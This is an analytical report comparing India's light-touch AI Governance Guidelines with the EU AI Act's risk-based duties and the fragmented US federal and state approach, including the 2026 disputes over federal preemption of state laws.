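# India's light-touch AI regulation compared with the EU and US approaches

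## The three approaches in outline

India's light-touch approach to artificial intelligence (AI) relies on existing laws, voluntary measures and a few narrow binding rules. Companies do not need a general licence or approval before they release a system. The main statement of the policy is the non-binding *India AI Governance Guidelines*, written by a government committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI, released the Guidelines in November 2025. The European Union took nearly the opposite approach in 2024 with its AI Act, a single binding regulation that covers AI in every sector. The United States has no comparable federal statute.

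Supporters of India's policy describe it as a middle course between Europe's binding law and a free market. Some also recommend it to the Global South, a loose term for the lower- and middle-income countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific.

### Kinds of rules

A rule is binding when a court, ministry or regulator can enforce it, for example by fining a company, ordering a product off the market or awarding compensation. Non-binding rules, often called soft law, include principles, guidelines, technical standards and voluntary commitments. Amlan Mohanty, an Indian technology lawyer who helped to draft the Guidelines, gives a fairly strict test for non-binding frameworks in a paper on AI self-regulation. Under this test, firms must be free to stay out, and the framework must create no legal obligations. A firm that breaks its commitments may damage its reputation or lose its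 membership of an industry body, but it must not face civil or criminal penalties.

Co-regulation falls between self-regulation and binding law. A government develops or endorses a standard, and industry applies it. Mohanty and Sahu (2024) describe the usual trade-off in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a study for the think tank Carnegie India. Self-regulation draws on industry's expertise and adapts quickly, but nobody can enforce it. Binding law makes clear who is accountable for what, but it can be slow, and the officials who apply it may not understand the technology. In principle, co-regulation offers some of the advantages of both, but Mohanty and Sahu advised India against it until it had worked in other fields. The government had already rejected several co-regulation proposals from the online gaming industry, and they saw little political will to give up authority.

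Rules also differ in when they take effect. Suppose a start-up sells a model that scores loan applicants. If the law imposes duties before release, the start-up must test and document the model, and perhaps obtain approval, before the first bank uses it. This can prevent harm, but it adds costs to every product the law covers, including harmless ones. If the law instead relies on liability after harm, the start-up can sell the model at once, and an applicant whom it wrongly rejects can complain or sue. This costs a careful company little, but it works only if the applicant can find out that a model made the decision, show that the decision was wrong and reach an authority willing to act.

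For businesses, this difference affects how quickly they can deploy AI. Yash Shah, who runs a software company, gave a similar example in *India charts its own course on AI regulation*, Murali Krishnan's (2025) article about the Guidelines on the German broadcaster DW's website. Shah expected a financial start-up in Bengaluru to deploy a lending model faster under India's voluntary safeguards than under the EU's mandatory risk classification. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether the model would treat borrowers fairly.

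A government can also leave AI to its sector regulators, each of which oversees one field. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) supervises banks, the Securities and Exchange Board of India supervises financial markets, and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India covers telecommunications. In the loan example, the RBI could use its existing banking powers to set conditions for any bank that uses the model, without an AI statute. Sector regulators know their industries and already have staff who inspect firms. But some uses of AI fall in no regulator's field, or in several at once. The Guidelines committee also acknowledged that regulatory capacity is limited and that there is no lead regulator for emerging technologies.

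### India, the EU and the US

India's committee recommended that sector regulators govern the applications of AI, not the underlying technology. It found that existing law covers many of the risks. The Information Technology Act of 2000 and the criminal code apply to anyone who impersonates someone with a deepfake (a convincing fake image, voice or video made with AI), and the data protection act of 2023 governs the use of personal data to train models without consent. The recommendations follow seven guiding principles, or sutras, including "Innovation over Restraint". The committee advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary". Mondaq's compliance guide, *AI Regulation in India*, describes the result as a layered framework of existing laws, guidance, targeted amendments and sector rules, and warns against mistaking it for a lack of regulation.

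The EU's AI Act sets duties according to the risk a system poses. It bans a few practices. One, the National Law Review explains, is the use of manipulative techniques that impair people's ability to make informed decisions and cause significant harm. High-risk systems face strict documentation and compliance requirements, with penalties for companies that fail to meet them. Mohanty and Sahu classed the Act as binding regulation with provisions for co-regulation.

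At the federal level, the United States has relied mainly on voluntary commitments, executive orders and non-binding guidance such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. Individual states pass binding laws, though the federal government contests their right to do so. An annex to the Guidelines describes the American approach as "pro-innovation", with an emphasis on infrastructure, diplomacy and American leadership. Murali Krishnan called American policy "fragmented", which is a better description than "free-market" for a country with fifty state legislatures.

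### How the Guidelines came about

India's position on AI regulation shifted before it settled on its policy. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, as Mohanty and Sahu point out, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that mentioned regulating high-risk AI systems. In November 2023 the ministry set up a subcommittee to look for gaps in the law, under an advisory group chaired by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser.

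Before the subcommittee had published anything, MeitY tried a much stricter approach. On 1 March 2024, shortly before a general election and amid public alarm over deepfakes, it sent an advisory to online platforms. According to the text NDTV published, the advisory said that anyone offering an "under-testing / unreliable" AI model to users in India needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India". It also called for labels on synthetic content that could mislead people, and for safeguards against bias and threats to the election. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done.

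Start-ups reacted angrily. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India" (IPRMENTLAW, 2024). *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) reports fears that a permission rule would favour large firms with the staff to handle paperwork. The advisory's scope was unclear because the ministry had not defined "platform" or "unreliable". The junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then wrote on X that the advisory applied only to large platforms and not to start-ups, but its text contained no such limit.

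The advisory's legal force was also doubtful. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains that such advisories are not binding under Indian law, although this one warned of penalties under the Information Technology Act. India might therefore have struggled to enforce the advisory, which was the closest the country had come to requiring approval before release.

On 15 March, two weeks after the first advisory, MeitY replaced it. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report, but companies still had to label the output of unreliable models as fallible, and platforms still had to keep AI tools from producing unlawful content or threatening elections. The warning of prosecution now also covered users.

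The ministry reversed itself so quickly partly because of who had wanted the rule. An official told Mohanty and Sahu that the March advisory came from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. Nachiappan took the two-week reversal as evidence of an agile government. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, is more critical, arguing that rules a single ministry makes without a vote in Parliament are "easy to issue and just as easy to reverse". Both readings fit the facts, because companies got a correction faster than any legislature could have managed but were still not protected against another advisory.

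The subcommittee's draft appeared on 6 January 2025, according to the Centre for Internet & Society, a research organisation that commented on it. The draft favoured coordination across the whole of government and voluntary commitments by industry. Public consultation closed on 27 February and drew more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals.

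In July 2025 MeitY appointed a second committee to review the comments and write the final text. Ravindran, Debjani Ghosh of the government think tank NITI Aayog and Sharad Sharma of the software-industry group iSPIRT served on both this committee and the earlier subcommittee, so they had a large part in both drafts. The other members included MeitY officials, the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan, the Microsoft researcher Kalika Bali and Mohanty. Nobody on the published list came from a consumer or civil-liberties organisation.

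The Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, unveiled the Guidelines on 5 November 2025. At the launch, MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, described the aim as "using existing legislation wherever possible", in the words of the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). The committee had concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". Law School Policy Review (2026) recounts that officials had already warned repeatedly that an early statute in such a changeable field could turn out "half-baked".

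The launch made the government's commitment to the Guidelines seem clearer than it is. Matthan (2025), in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation*, explains that the document contains the committee's recommendations, which the government must review before deciding what to carry out. Treating every proposal in it as settled Indian policy is therefore premature.

Some sources date the Guidelines to February 2026. This confusion comes from the government's publicity for the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi that month, which presented the November document a second time. A background note of 15 February, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), describes them as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026", and a news agency report of the same day, which The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reproduces, says they were "released ahead of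 the summit". The note updates some figures and adds measures the government had taken since November, but it describes the same July 2025 committee, seven principles and four-part structure.

### Mohanty's claim of a middle path

On 19 February 2026, during the summit, the news agency ANI carried the best-known version of the argument for India's position. Mohanty called India's policy a "light-touch, agile, flexible framework" and said the government would address specific risks such as deepfakes with "very targeted regulation". The ANI report, reproduced in Lokmat Times as *India positions balanced AI regulation as model for global south* (2026), places this policy between sweeping legislation and a largely free-market approach. In the report, Mohanty also suggested that the policy could serve as an example for other countries in the Global South.

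The agency quotes Mohanty for only part of this and paraphrases the comparison with other jurisdictions and the remark about an example for the Global South. Its report cites the EU's AI Act as the example of sweeping legislation but names no country as the free-market example. Many readers will assume the United States is meant, and Mohanty's paper on self-regulation gives some support for that, since it describes the US and the UK as generally opposed to rules that could stifle innovation. By the summer of 2026 that description had become less accurate for the US, which makes a middle position harder to define. In a July interview, S. Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, said the US had been the "loudest voice" against regulating AI and was now restricting access to certain frontier models, the most capable ones (Prokerala, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation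 in focus*, 2026).

Three months before the summit, Mohanty had described the policy differently to DW. He contrasted the EU's "strict, rule-based obligations" with an Indian approach that "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures". In the remarks DW quoted, he did not mention targeted intervention. A likely reason is that in November 2025 the government had only proposed mandatory labels for AI-generated content, which it adopted in February 2026. Pattanaik counts those labels as India's first binding rules made specifically for AI.

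In the 2024 Carnegie paper, Mohanty and Sahu recommended a light-touch, voluntary approach "at least for now", meaning the next six to twelve months. They also wanted Parliament to empower the government to impose duties on companies once there was evidence of market failure, and they suggested considering new rights, such as a right to object to automated decisions. This programme was more demanding than "light-touch" suggests. Their table of national approaches put the United States under self-regulation, the type they recommended for India. On that classification, India would sit beside the US rather than between the US and Europe. India's binding rules on particular harms move it towards the middle, but they are not part of the voluntary framework that the Guidelines set up.

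Mohanty is also describing a policy he helped to write. DW introduced him as one of its lead authors, but the official list names him as a committee member and Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan of IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, as lead writer. He was a fellow at Carnegie India and had earlier led Google's public policy work in the country, according to his staff profile, Carnegie India's *Amlan Mohanty*. In April 2026, after the summit, he joined the American AI company Anthropic, CIO Insider reported. Few people know the Guidelines better, but his role in writing them and his industry ties are reasons to check his account against others.

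Others criticised the Guidelines from the start. Pawan Duggal, a lawyer who specialises in cybersecurity, told DW that companies face no legal consequences for ignoring them and that India needs a dedicated AI law. Urvashi Aneja of the research firm Digital Futures Lab objected that the committee had set goals without showing how India would reach them, and had overlooked job losses, psychological harm and market concentration. The criticism about market concentration may be too harsh, since the government's February note on the Guidelines lists it among the risks. Her objection that the committee did not show how to reach its goals is harder to answer, because much of the document consists of bodies to set up and frameworks still to write.

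Mohanty's claim holds only if companies adopt voluntary measures, binding rules stay as narrow as "very targeted" implies, and existing laws work for people harmed by AI systems. It also requires that any country copying the model have regulators and courts able to apply its own existing laws to AI, which is a lot to assume of many governments, including India's.

India's ministers have become less sure that existing law is enough. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country needs a new law specific to AI. In October he promised a consultation paper within a month.

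## Choosing between guidelines, a statute and separate state laws

A government has to choose a legal instrument before it can decide what companies must do about AI. India chose guidelines, and the EU chose a statute. In the United States, Congress has chosen neither, and several states have passed their own laws.

### The principles and pillars of India's Guidelines

India's seven sutras come from the financial sector. An RBI committee known as FREE-AI published them in August 2025 for banks and other financial firms, and Ravindran's committee adapted them for use in every sector. In the *India AI Governance Guidelines* they read roughly as follows:

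1. Trust is the Foundation: people will not adopt AI at scale unless they trust the technology, the companies that build it and the bodies that supervise it.
2. People First: humans should, as far as possible, keep final control over AI systems.
3. Innovation over Restraint: governance should encourage adoption, on a condition discussed below.
4. Fairness and Equity: developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, especially against marginalised communities.
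5. Accountability: responsibility should depend on a company's function, the risk of harm and the care expected of it.
6. Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get clear explanations of how a system works, as far as this is technically feasible.
7. Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should detect anomalies, withstand shocks and use resources sparingly.

The title of the third sutra is blunter than its text. The committee wrote: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Read strictly, this is a tie-breaker. Suppose the RBI is deciding whether banks need its approval before they use a loan-scoring model. If a yearly audit would prevent as much harm as prior approval, the principle favours the audit. If there is evidence that unapproved models reject borrowers unfairly, other things are no longer equal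 and the principle does not settle the matter. The committee gave regulators no method for judging when things are equal, and it did not rank the sutras beyond calling trust the foundation. Regulators with opposite views on restraint could therefore cite the third sutra in good faith.

The committee grouped its recommendations into six pillars under three headings: enablement (infrastructure and capacity building), regulation (policy and risk mitigation), and oversight (accountability and institutions). A third of the framework covers measures that a European lawyer would hardly call regulation, such as subsidised processors, shared datasets, and training for civil servants and police. The committee included them because developers need representative test data to check whether a system treats Indian users fairly, and computing power to test safeguards for a whole population.

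Under the institutions pillar, the committee proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries and regulators, an expert committee to advise it, and a larger role for the AI Safety Institute in testing and draft standards. None of the three could fine a company, and enforcement stays with existing ministries and regulators.

India regulates applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. In medicine, for example, no ministry regulates image recognition as such, but the law can regulate what a clinic does with it. The committee's example is the act that bans prenatal sex selection. A clinic could misuse an AI model that reads radiology images to find out the sex of a foetus, so the committee wanted the government to review the act with such models in mind. This approach keeps each rule close to a known harm, and the rule does not go out of date when the technology changes.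 However, officials have to review the laws of every sector separately. The approach also works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, which nobody supervises as a product until someone puts it to a regulated use.

The committee advised regulators to first address real and present harm, or threats to life, livelihood or well-being. They should then choose the least burdensome instrument that achieves the aim, whether an industry code, a technical standard, an advisory or a binding rule. It also advised them to avoid approvals and licences unless they deem them necessary, and to review whatever they adopt. This is advice, and each regulator still acts under its own statute, so the Guidelines would not stop the RBI, for example, from requiring its approval for every lending model.

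### The case for relying on existing laws

The committee's case against a separate AI law rests largely on an annex that matches harms to existing statutes. False advertising about an AI service falls under the Consumer Protection Act of 2019, and trading algorithms that manipulate the market fall under securities and banking law. Since 2022, CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, has required organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days. The committee believes these duties already cover AI systems built into cloud services and financial technology.

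This argument is fairly strong. Courts and regulators can apply these laws today, whereas a new statute would take years to draft, need officials to enforce it and require a definition of AI that might become outdated. Whether a fraudster used a language model also makes little difference to the victim.

Other entries in the annex are weaker. For discrimination by AI recruitment tools, the committee lists four laws, which cover disability, transgender persons, wages, and atrocities against the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (the official names for historically disadvantaged groups). None is a general ban on discrimination by private employers, so a Muslim applicant whom a model marks down because of his name would struggle to find a remedy among them. The committee also relied on the 2023 data protection act for the use of personal data in training, but the act was not yet in force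 when the committee wrote because the government had not issued the final rules.

Existing copyright law may be a problem for developers. The committee noted that India's exceptions for research do not extend to commercial use and so may not cover much of modern model training. It favoured changing the law to allow text and data mining, with protections for copyright holders. It also found that the Information Technology Act, written more than two decades ago, is unclear about how its categories apply to systems that generate content themselves. The act's term "intermediary" (a service that handles other people's electronic records) is broad enough to include cyber cafés.

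The committee's position was more qualified than the slogan "existing laws are enough". It found that existing law can address many of the risks, but it called a full review of the gaps urgent and put new laws in the long-term part of its action plan. Its conclusion that India needed no separate statute depended on its assessment of the risks in 2025 and on timely enforcement, which the committee asked for but could not ensure.

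### Voluntary measures and their incentives

Voluntary measures are meant to cover what existing law does not. The committee described four kinds: a company's own principles, technical standards, joint commitments by industry, and audits that lead to certification. Besides being fast, these measures produce results that regulators can use as evidence for later rules. Low-risk products might need only a transparency report and a complaints channel, while systems in health or finance might need more. The committee expected regulators to make some of these measures compulsory eventually.

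In April 2025, three months before he joined the committee, Mohanty published *Making AI Self-Regulation Work*, a paper that tried to explain why a company would take on costs that its competitors can avoid. After interviewing more than a dozen unnamed experts, he concluded that self-regulation is unlikely to work without adequate market incentives, of which financial incentives were "arguably the most important". The government could, for example, make voluntary commitments a condition of public contracts or of grants from IndiaAI.

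The committee adopted the idea of incentives but gave a milder set of examples. Companies that adopt voluntary safeguards could get access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments with some legal requirements relaxed. They could also receive technical help and public recognition, such as a certificate or government endorsement. The committee also said venture capital should go to responsible firms, but did not explain who would direct private investors to them. It left out public contracts, the first example in Mohanty's paper. It did propose tax rebates for small businesses that buy certified AI products. This could create demand for certification, but the rebate would go to the buyer rather than the company adopting the safeguards.

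Mohanty pointed out that incentives are hard to design for a large number of companies, and that start-ups and foreign multinationals respond to different ones. Making sign-up a condition of government contracts also fits poorly with his definition of self-regulation, which requires that companies join freely. A firm that depends on government work would have little choice about signing up.

The committee adopted the six mechanisms in Mohanty's paper to hold companies to their promises without legal penalties: transparency reports, internal policies, certification, monitoring by competitors and civil society, hearings before regulators or parliamentary bodies, and technical controls built into products. Most of these work through reputation. For example, a transparency report puts pressure on a company only if its customers read about a problem and can buy elsewhere.

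A start-up that depends on one of a few large AI suppliers is badly placed to punish it for a broken promise. In October 2025, a month before the Guidelines appeared, the Competition Commission of India published a market study of AI. It described a few large firms as holding strong positions in chips, cloud computing and foundation models (the large models on which others build), while Indian start-ups mostly make applications on top of them. Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, wrote in his foreword to the Guidelines that a few global players control most of the world's computing power, data and models. Yet one of the Commission's own recommendations was that companies audit their algorithms themselves for competition problems. That measure is also voluntary, although the Commission can investigate and fine firms that break competition law.

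Voluntary commitments also seem to work best when a regulator could replace them with something stricter. Mohanty found that companies feel more pressure to follow a voluntary standard from the RBI than one from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a technical standards body, because the RBI has legal powers it could use. He described a "tacit understanding" that the government would introduce binding rules if self-regulation failed. The civil-society groups he covers went further, calling self-regulation self-serving and asking for binding rules alongside it. Mohanty disclosed that he advised organisations that could benefit from his findings, which makes his emphasis on incentives and outside pressure more convincing, because it concedes a point to the critics. The government also acknowledged in its February 2026 note, also titled *India AI Governance Guidelines*, that current voluntary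 frameworks "lack legal enforceability".

### The techno-legal approach

India's committee hoped that technology could do some of the enforcing through what it calls a techno-legal approach, in which "digital architecture enforces what law requires". Engineers build a legal requirement into a system so that the system cannot easily operate without meeting it. India has already used this method at scale in its digital public infrastructure, the shared state-backed systems for identity, payments and data exchange.

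The main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which Indian developers first deployed in finance. When a loan applicant wants to share bank records with a lender, they give permission electronically, and the system turns it into a consent token, a digital record of what may be shared. The bank's system releases the data only if the token is valid. The law requires consent, and the software checks for it every time without an inspector. The transaction also leaves a record that an auditor can examine later.

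A proposed version, DEPA for AI Training, would apply the same idea to the personal data that developers use to train models. It would combine permissions with privacy-enhancing technologies, which let a developer learn from data without seeing it in full. The committee noted that these technologies can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks, and that control over the training data does little to govern what the model does afterwards. For example, a lending model trained entirely on data that people agreed to share can still discriminate. The committee therefore also wanted algorithmic audits, transparency requirements and sector-specific rules for sensitive uses.

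The method suits rules that a computer can check, such as whether a consent token is valid. It is less suited to judging whether a loan decision was fair, which depends on the circumstances and on what a society means by fairness. The committee advised regulators to use techno-legal tools for policies that already exist, which is sensible because engineers would otherwise end up making the policy themselves. Unless a law or contract obliges a developer to use DEPA, the system controls only those who choose to connect to it.

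### Why the EU chose a single regulation

Before it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the European Commission considered options close to India's policy. Its impact assessment compared a voluntary labelling scheme, separate measures for particular sectors, a general law with duties based on risk, and a law imposing duties on all AI systems. The Commission chose the risk-based law and added voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk.

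The European Commission's main legal argument for the AI Act was the single market. Some member states were already considering national rules on AI, and a company selling the same product across the EU could have faced 27 versions of the law. The Commission also wanted to protect health, safety and fundamental rights to the same standard everywhere. It therefore proposed a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. A directive would have left room for national differences, because each parliament must first write it into its own law.

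The AI Act largely prevents member states from adding their own requirements on the matters it covers, with some exceptions. For instance, a country may keep or pass laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. The Act's rules are demanding, but companies get a single set to follow across the EU. National authorities still do much of the enforcement, however, and may interpret the rules differently.

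A statute is also slow to correct. When the EU decided that companies and standards bodies were not ready for the high-risk duties, it had to postpone them by passing an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026. This slowness also protects the public, because a European minister cannot drop the duties with a letter, the way MeitY dropped its permission rule in March 2024.

### American policy without a federal AI statute

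Like India, the United States regulates AI nationally through laws written for other purposes, which in the US include consumer protection, civil rights and medical device safety. Presidents have filled some of the gaps with executive orders, which direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law or, without authority from Congress, create general duties for private companies. A later president can also easily revoke them. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, and days later signed a new one telling agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

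In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which covers innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. It recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. Three more orders issued with the plan aimed to speed up permits for data centres, promote exports of American AI and keep federal agencies from buying models that the administration considers ideologically biased. The last order doesn't fit well with a free-market label, because it used federal purchasing power to influence what models produce.

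Meanwhile, US states have passed binding laws. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the most ambitious attempt at a general law, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Texas passed a narrower law, in force since January 2026, which mainly bans building or using AI for certain harmful purposes, including intentional discrimination. California has passed several laws on specific subjects, including companion chatbots and deepfakes. California, New York and Illinois also have laws on the most powerful models.

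A company that sells throughout the US has to track all of these state laws, so the American market may look more regulated to a software exporter in Bengaluru than the federal position suggests.

### The dispute over preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. Congress can state in a statute that it preempts state law, or a court can find a conflict even if the statute does not mention preemption. Members of Congress have proposed explicit preemption several times, in steadily narrower forms.

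| Proposal | State laws affected | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | State AI regulation in general, for ten years | Removed by the Senate |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically aimed at AI model development, for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers over catastrophic risk, in three areas | Introduced in the House, not passed |
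| Updated FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal standard | Summary published |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Within months, Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass preemption (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a draft that would have overridden some state laws and kept some state consumer protection powers. House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act the same day to defend the states' right to regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

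Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the 269-page June draft. It paired a three-year freeze on state laws with new federal duties for leading AI companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's trade news article *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The freeze covered laws "specifically targeting" AI development, according to a summary from Obernolte's office. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

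On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the freeze, arguing that it would limit their ability to act while AI was advancing quickly. The signatories were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Since nearly half were Republicans, the dispute is at least as much between Washington and the states as between the parties.

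Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July and its referral to two House committees. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists the bill's targets as the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models. A law like Colorado's, which covers discrimination in hiring and lending, would mostly stay in force.

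In a joint announcement from Obernolte's office, the sponsors said they want to avoid a "patchwork of state regulations". The European Commission made the same argument about EU member states. It is reasonable for models that a company trains once and sells everywhere, but it was much weaker for the 2025 moratorium. The EU limited national rules by putting a detailed common law in their place, while the moratorium would have restricted the states without setting a comparable federal standard.

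The White House has meanwhile tried to weaken state laws without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the effort from Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also put some federal broadband money at risk for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement's reasoning, a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

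Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC makes the same objection to the FTC's position. Butler is right in the narrow sense that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. But a court can strike one down, and the prospect of a lawsuit may be enough to make a legislature reconsider. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 act, and the state replaced it before any court had ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version, which relies mainly on notices to consumers, on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

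It is hard to tell how much of this was due to federal pressure. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act, and Colorado's legislators had already postponed it. Federal pressure seems more closely linked to the outcome in Utah, where a frontier AI bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia failed in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

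The law on preemption has not changed, but its prospects have, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by the Targeted News Service. The new version calls for "floor preemption", which would make the federal standard a minimum. State laws that protect people better would stand, and weaker ones would be overridden. Deciding which laws are stronger could be hard, since a state might demand faster incident reports than the federal law but cover fewer kinds of incident.

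At the beginning of December 2026, no federal statute displaces state AI laws in general, and the FTC's statement is still a proposal. State laws remain in force unless a court blocks them. The July bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Broadband Breakfast calls it the leading bill, but Axios expected in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own framework. Either version would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. Trump asked for a minimally burdensome standard, so he has little reason to sign a law that leaves the strictest state rules in place, though the White House could accept federal safety duties in return for a law that displaces more state rules.

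### Whether "free-market" describes the United States

The term "free-market" fits the White House's goals better than it fits current US law. The federal government has no general AI licensing system and has tried to remove state rules it considers burdensome. But those rules still bind companies, and some Republican legislators defend them. Even the House sponsors of preemption now pair it with audits and reporting duties for the largest developers.

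US state laws also weaken the claim that India's approach falls between those of the US and the EU. These laws cover hiring, chatbots, deepfakes and frontier models, and a developer with customers only in India probably faces fewer binding AI-specific rules than one with customers only in California. In choosing between guidelines and binding law, India is close to US federal policy, but the state laws bring the US as a whole closer to the EU than India is.

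## Sorting AI systems by risk and setting duties before use

Most AI systems do little harm, so regulating a spam filter as strictly as a medical scanner would waste a great deal of effort. A government that wants safeguards in place before anyone is hurt therefore has to decide which systems need them. The EU wrote a list of sensitive uses into the AI Act. India plans to build a classification from records of harm that has already happened. In the US, each state or city law defines its own scope, which can change quickly, as Colorado's did in May 2026.

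### The AI Act's risk categories

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. Image-recognition software carries no special duties when it sorts holiday photographs, but the same software carries heavy ones when police use it to pick out faces in recorded footage.

A short list of AI practices has been illegal in the EU since February 2025. It includes harmful manipulation, exploiting people's age, disability or poverty, scoring people on their social behaviour, predicting crimes from a personality profile alone, and building face databases by scraping the internet. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrowly defined cases. The Digital Omnibus added "nudification" apps to the list.

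High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Under the Act's classification article, which the European Commission reproduces online as *Article 6*, they include AI that is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a lift or a medical device, or that is itself such a product. The Omnibus narrowed this group, so AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

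Other systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections.

A system used in one of these areas is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically. The company that sells the system decides whether the exemption applies, records its reasons and enters the system in an EU database. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a passage on preventing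 circumvention, which seems wise because the company that first judges whether the exemption applies also benefits from it.

Below the high-risk category, the Act mostly requires transparency. A company that offers a chatbot must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and related duties cover labelling synthetic content. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems. Most other systems, such as spam filters and video games, count as minimal risk and face almost no duties, although companies must take some steps to train staff who work with AI. General-purpose models have separate rules.

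### Duties for high-risk systems

Most of the work falls on the provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. Before the first sale, the provider must:

- identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use
- train and test the system on relevant and sufficiently representative data, and check the data for bias
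- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs, so that an inspector can later reconstruct what the system did
- give customers instructions that state how accurate the system is and where it fails
- design the system so that a person can understand its output, override it or switch it off
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. For AI in regulated products, the assessment follows the procedure in the product's safety law, which often involves an outside body. The provider usually assesses Annex III systems itself. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal text of the Digital Omnibus, only biometric systems in Annex III can currently need an outside assessor. The provider signs a declaration, adds the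 CE mark found on European goods and registers the system in a public database. After the sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

The AI Act therefore requires less prior approval than its reputation suggests. No official signs off a credit-scoring model before a bank buys it. The developer certifies its own work and risks a fine if the work is poor. MeitY's short-lived permission rule of March 2024 was stricter than the AI Act on this one point, although India's policy is supposed to be the lighter of the two.

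Deployers, the organisations that use a system, have fewer duties. They must follow the instructions, have trained staff oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Public bodies, banks that score borrowers, and life and health insurers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, but most private employers do not have to.

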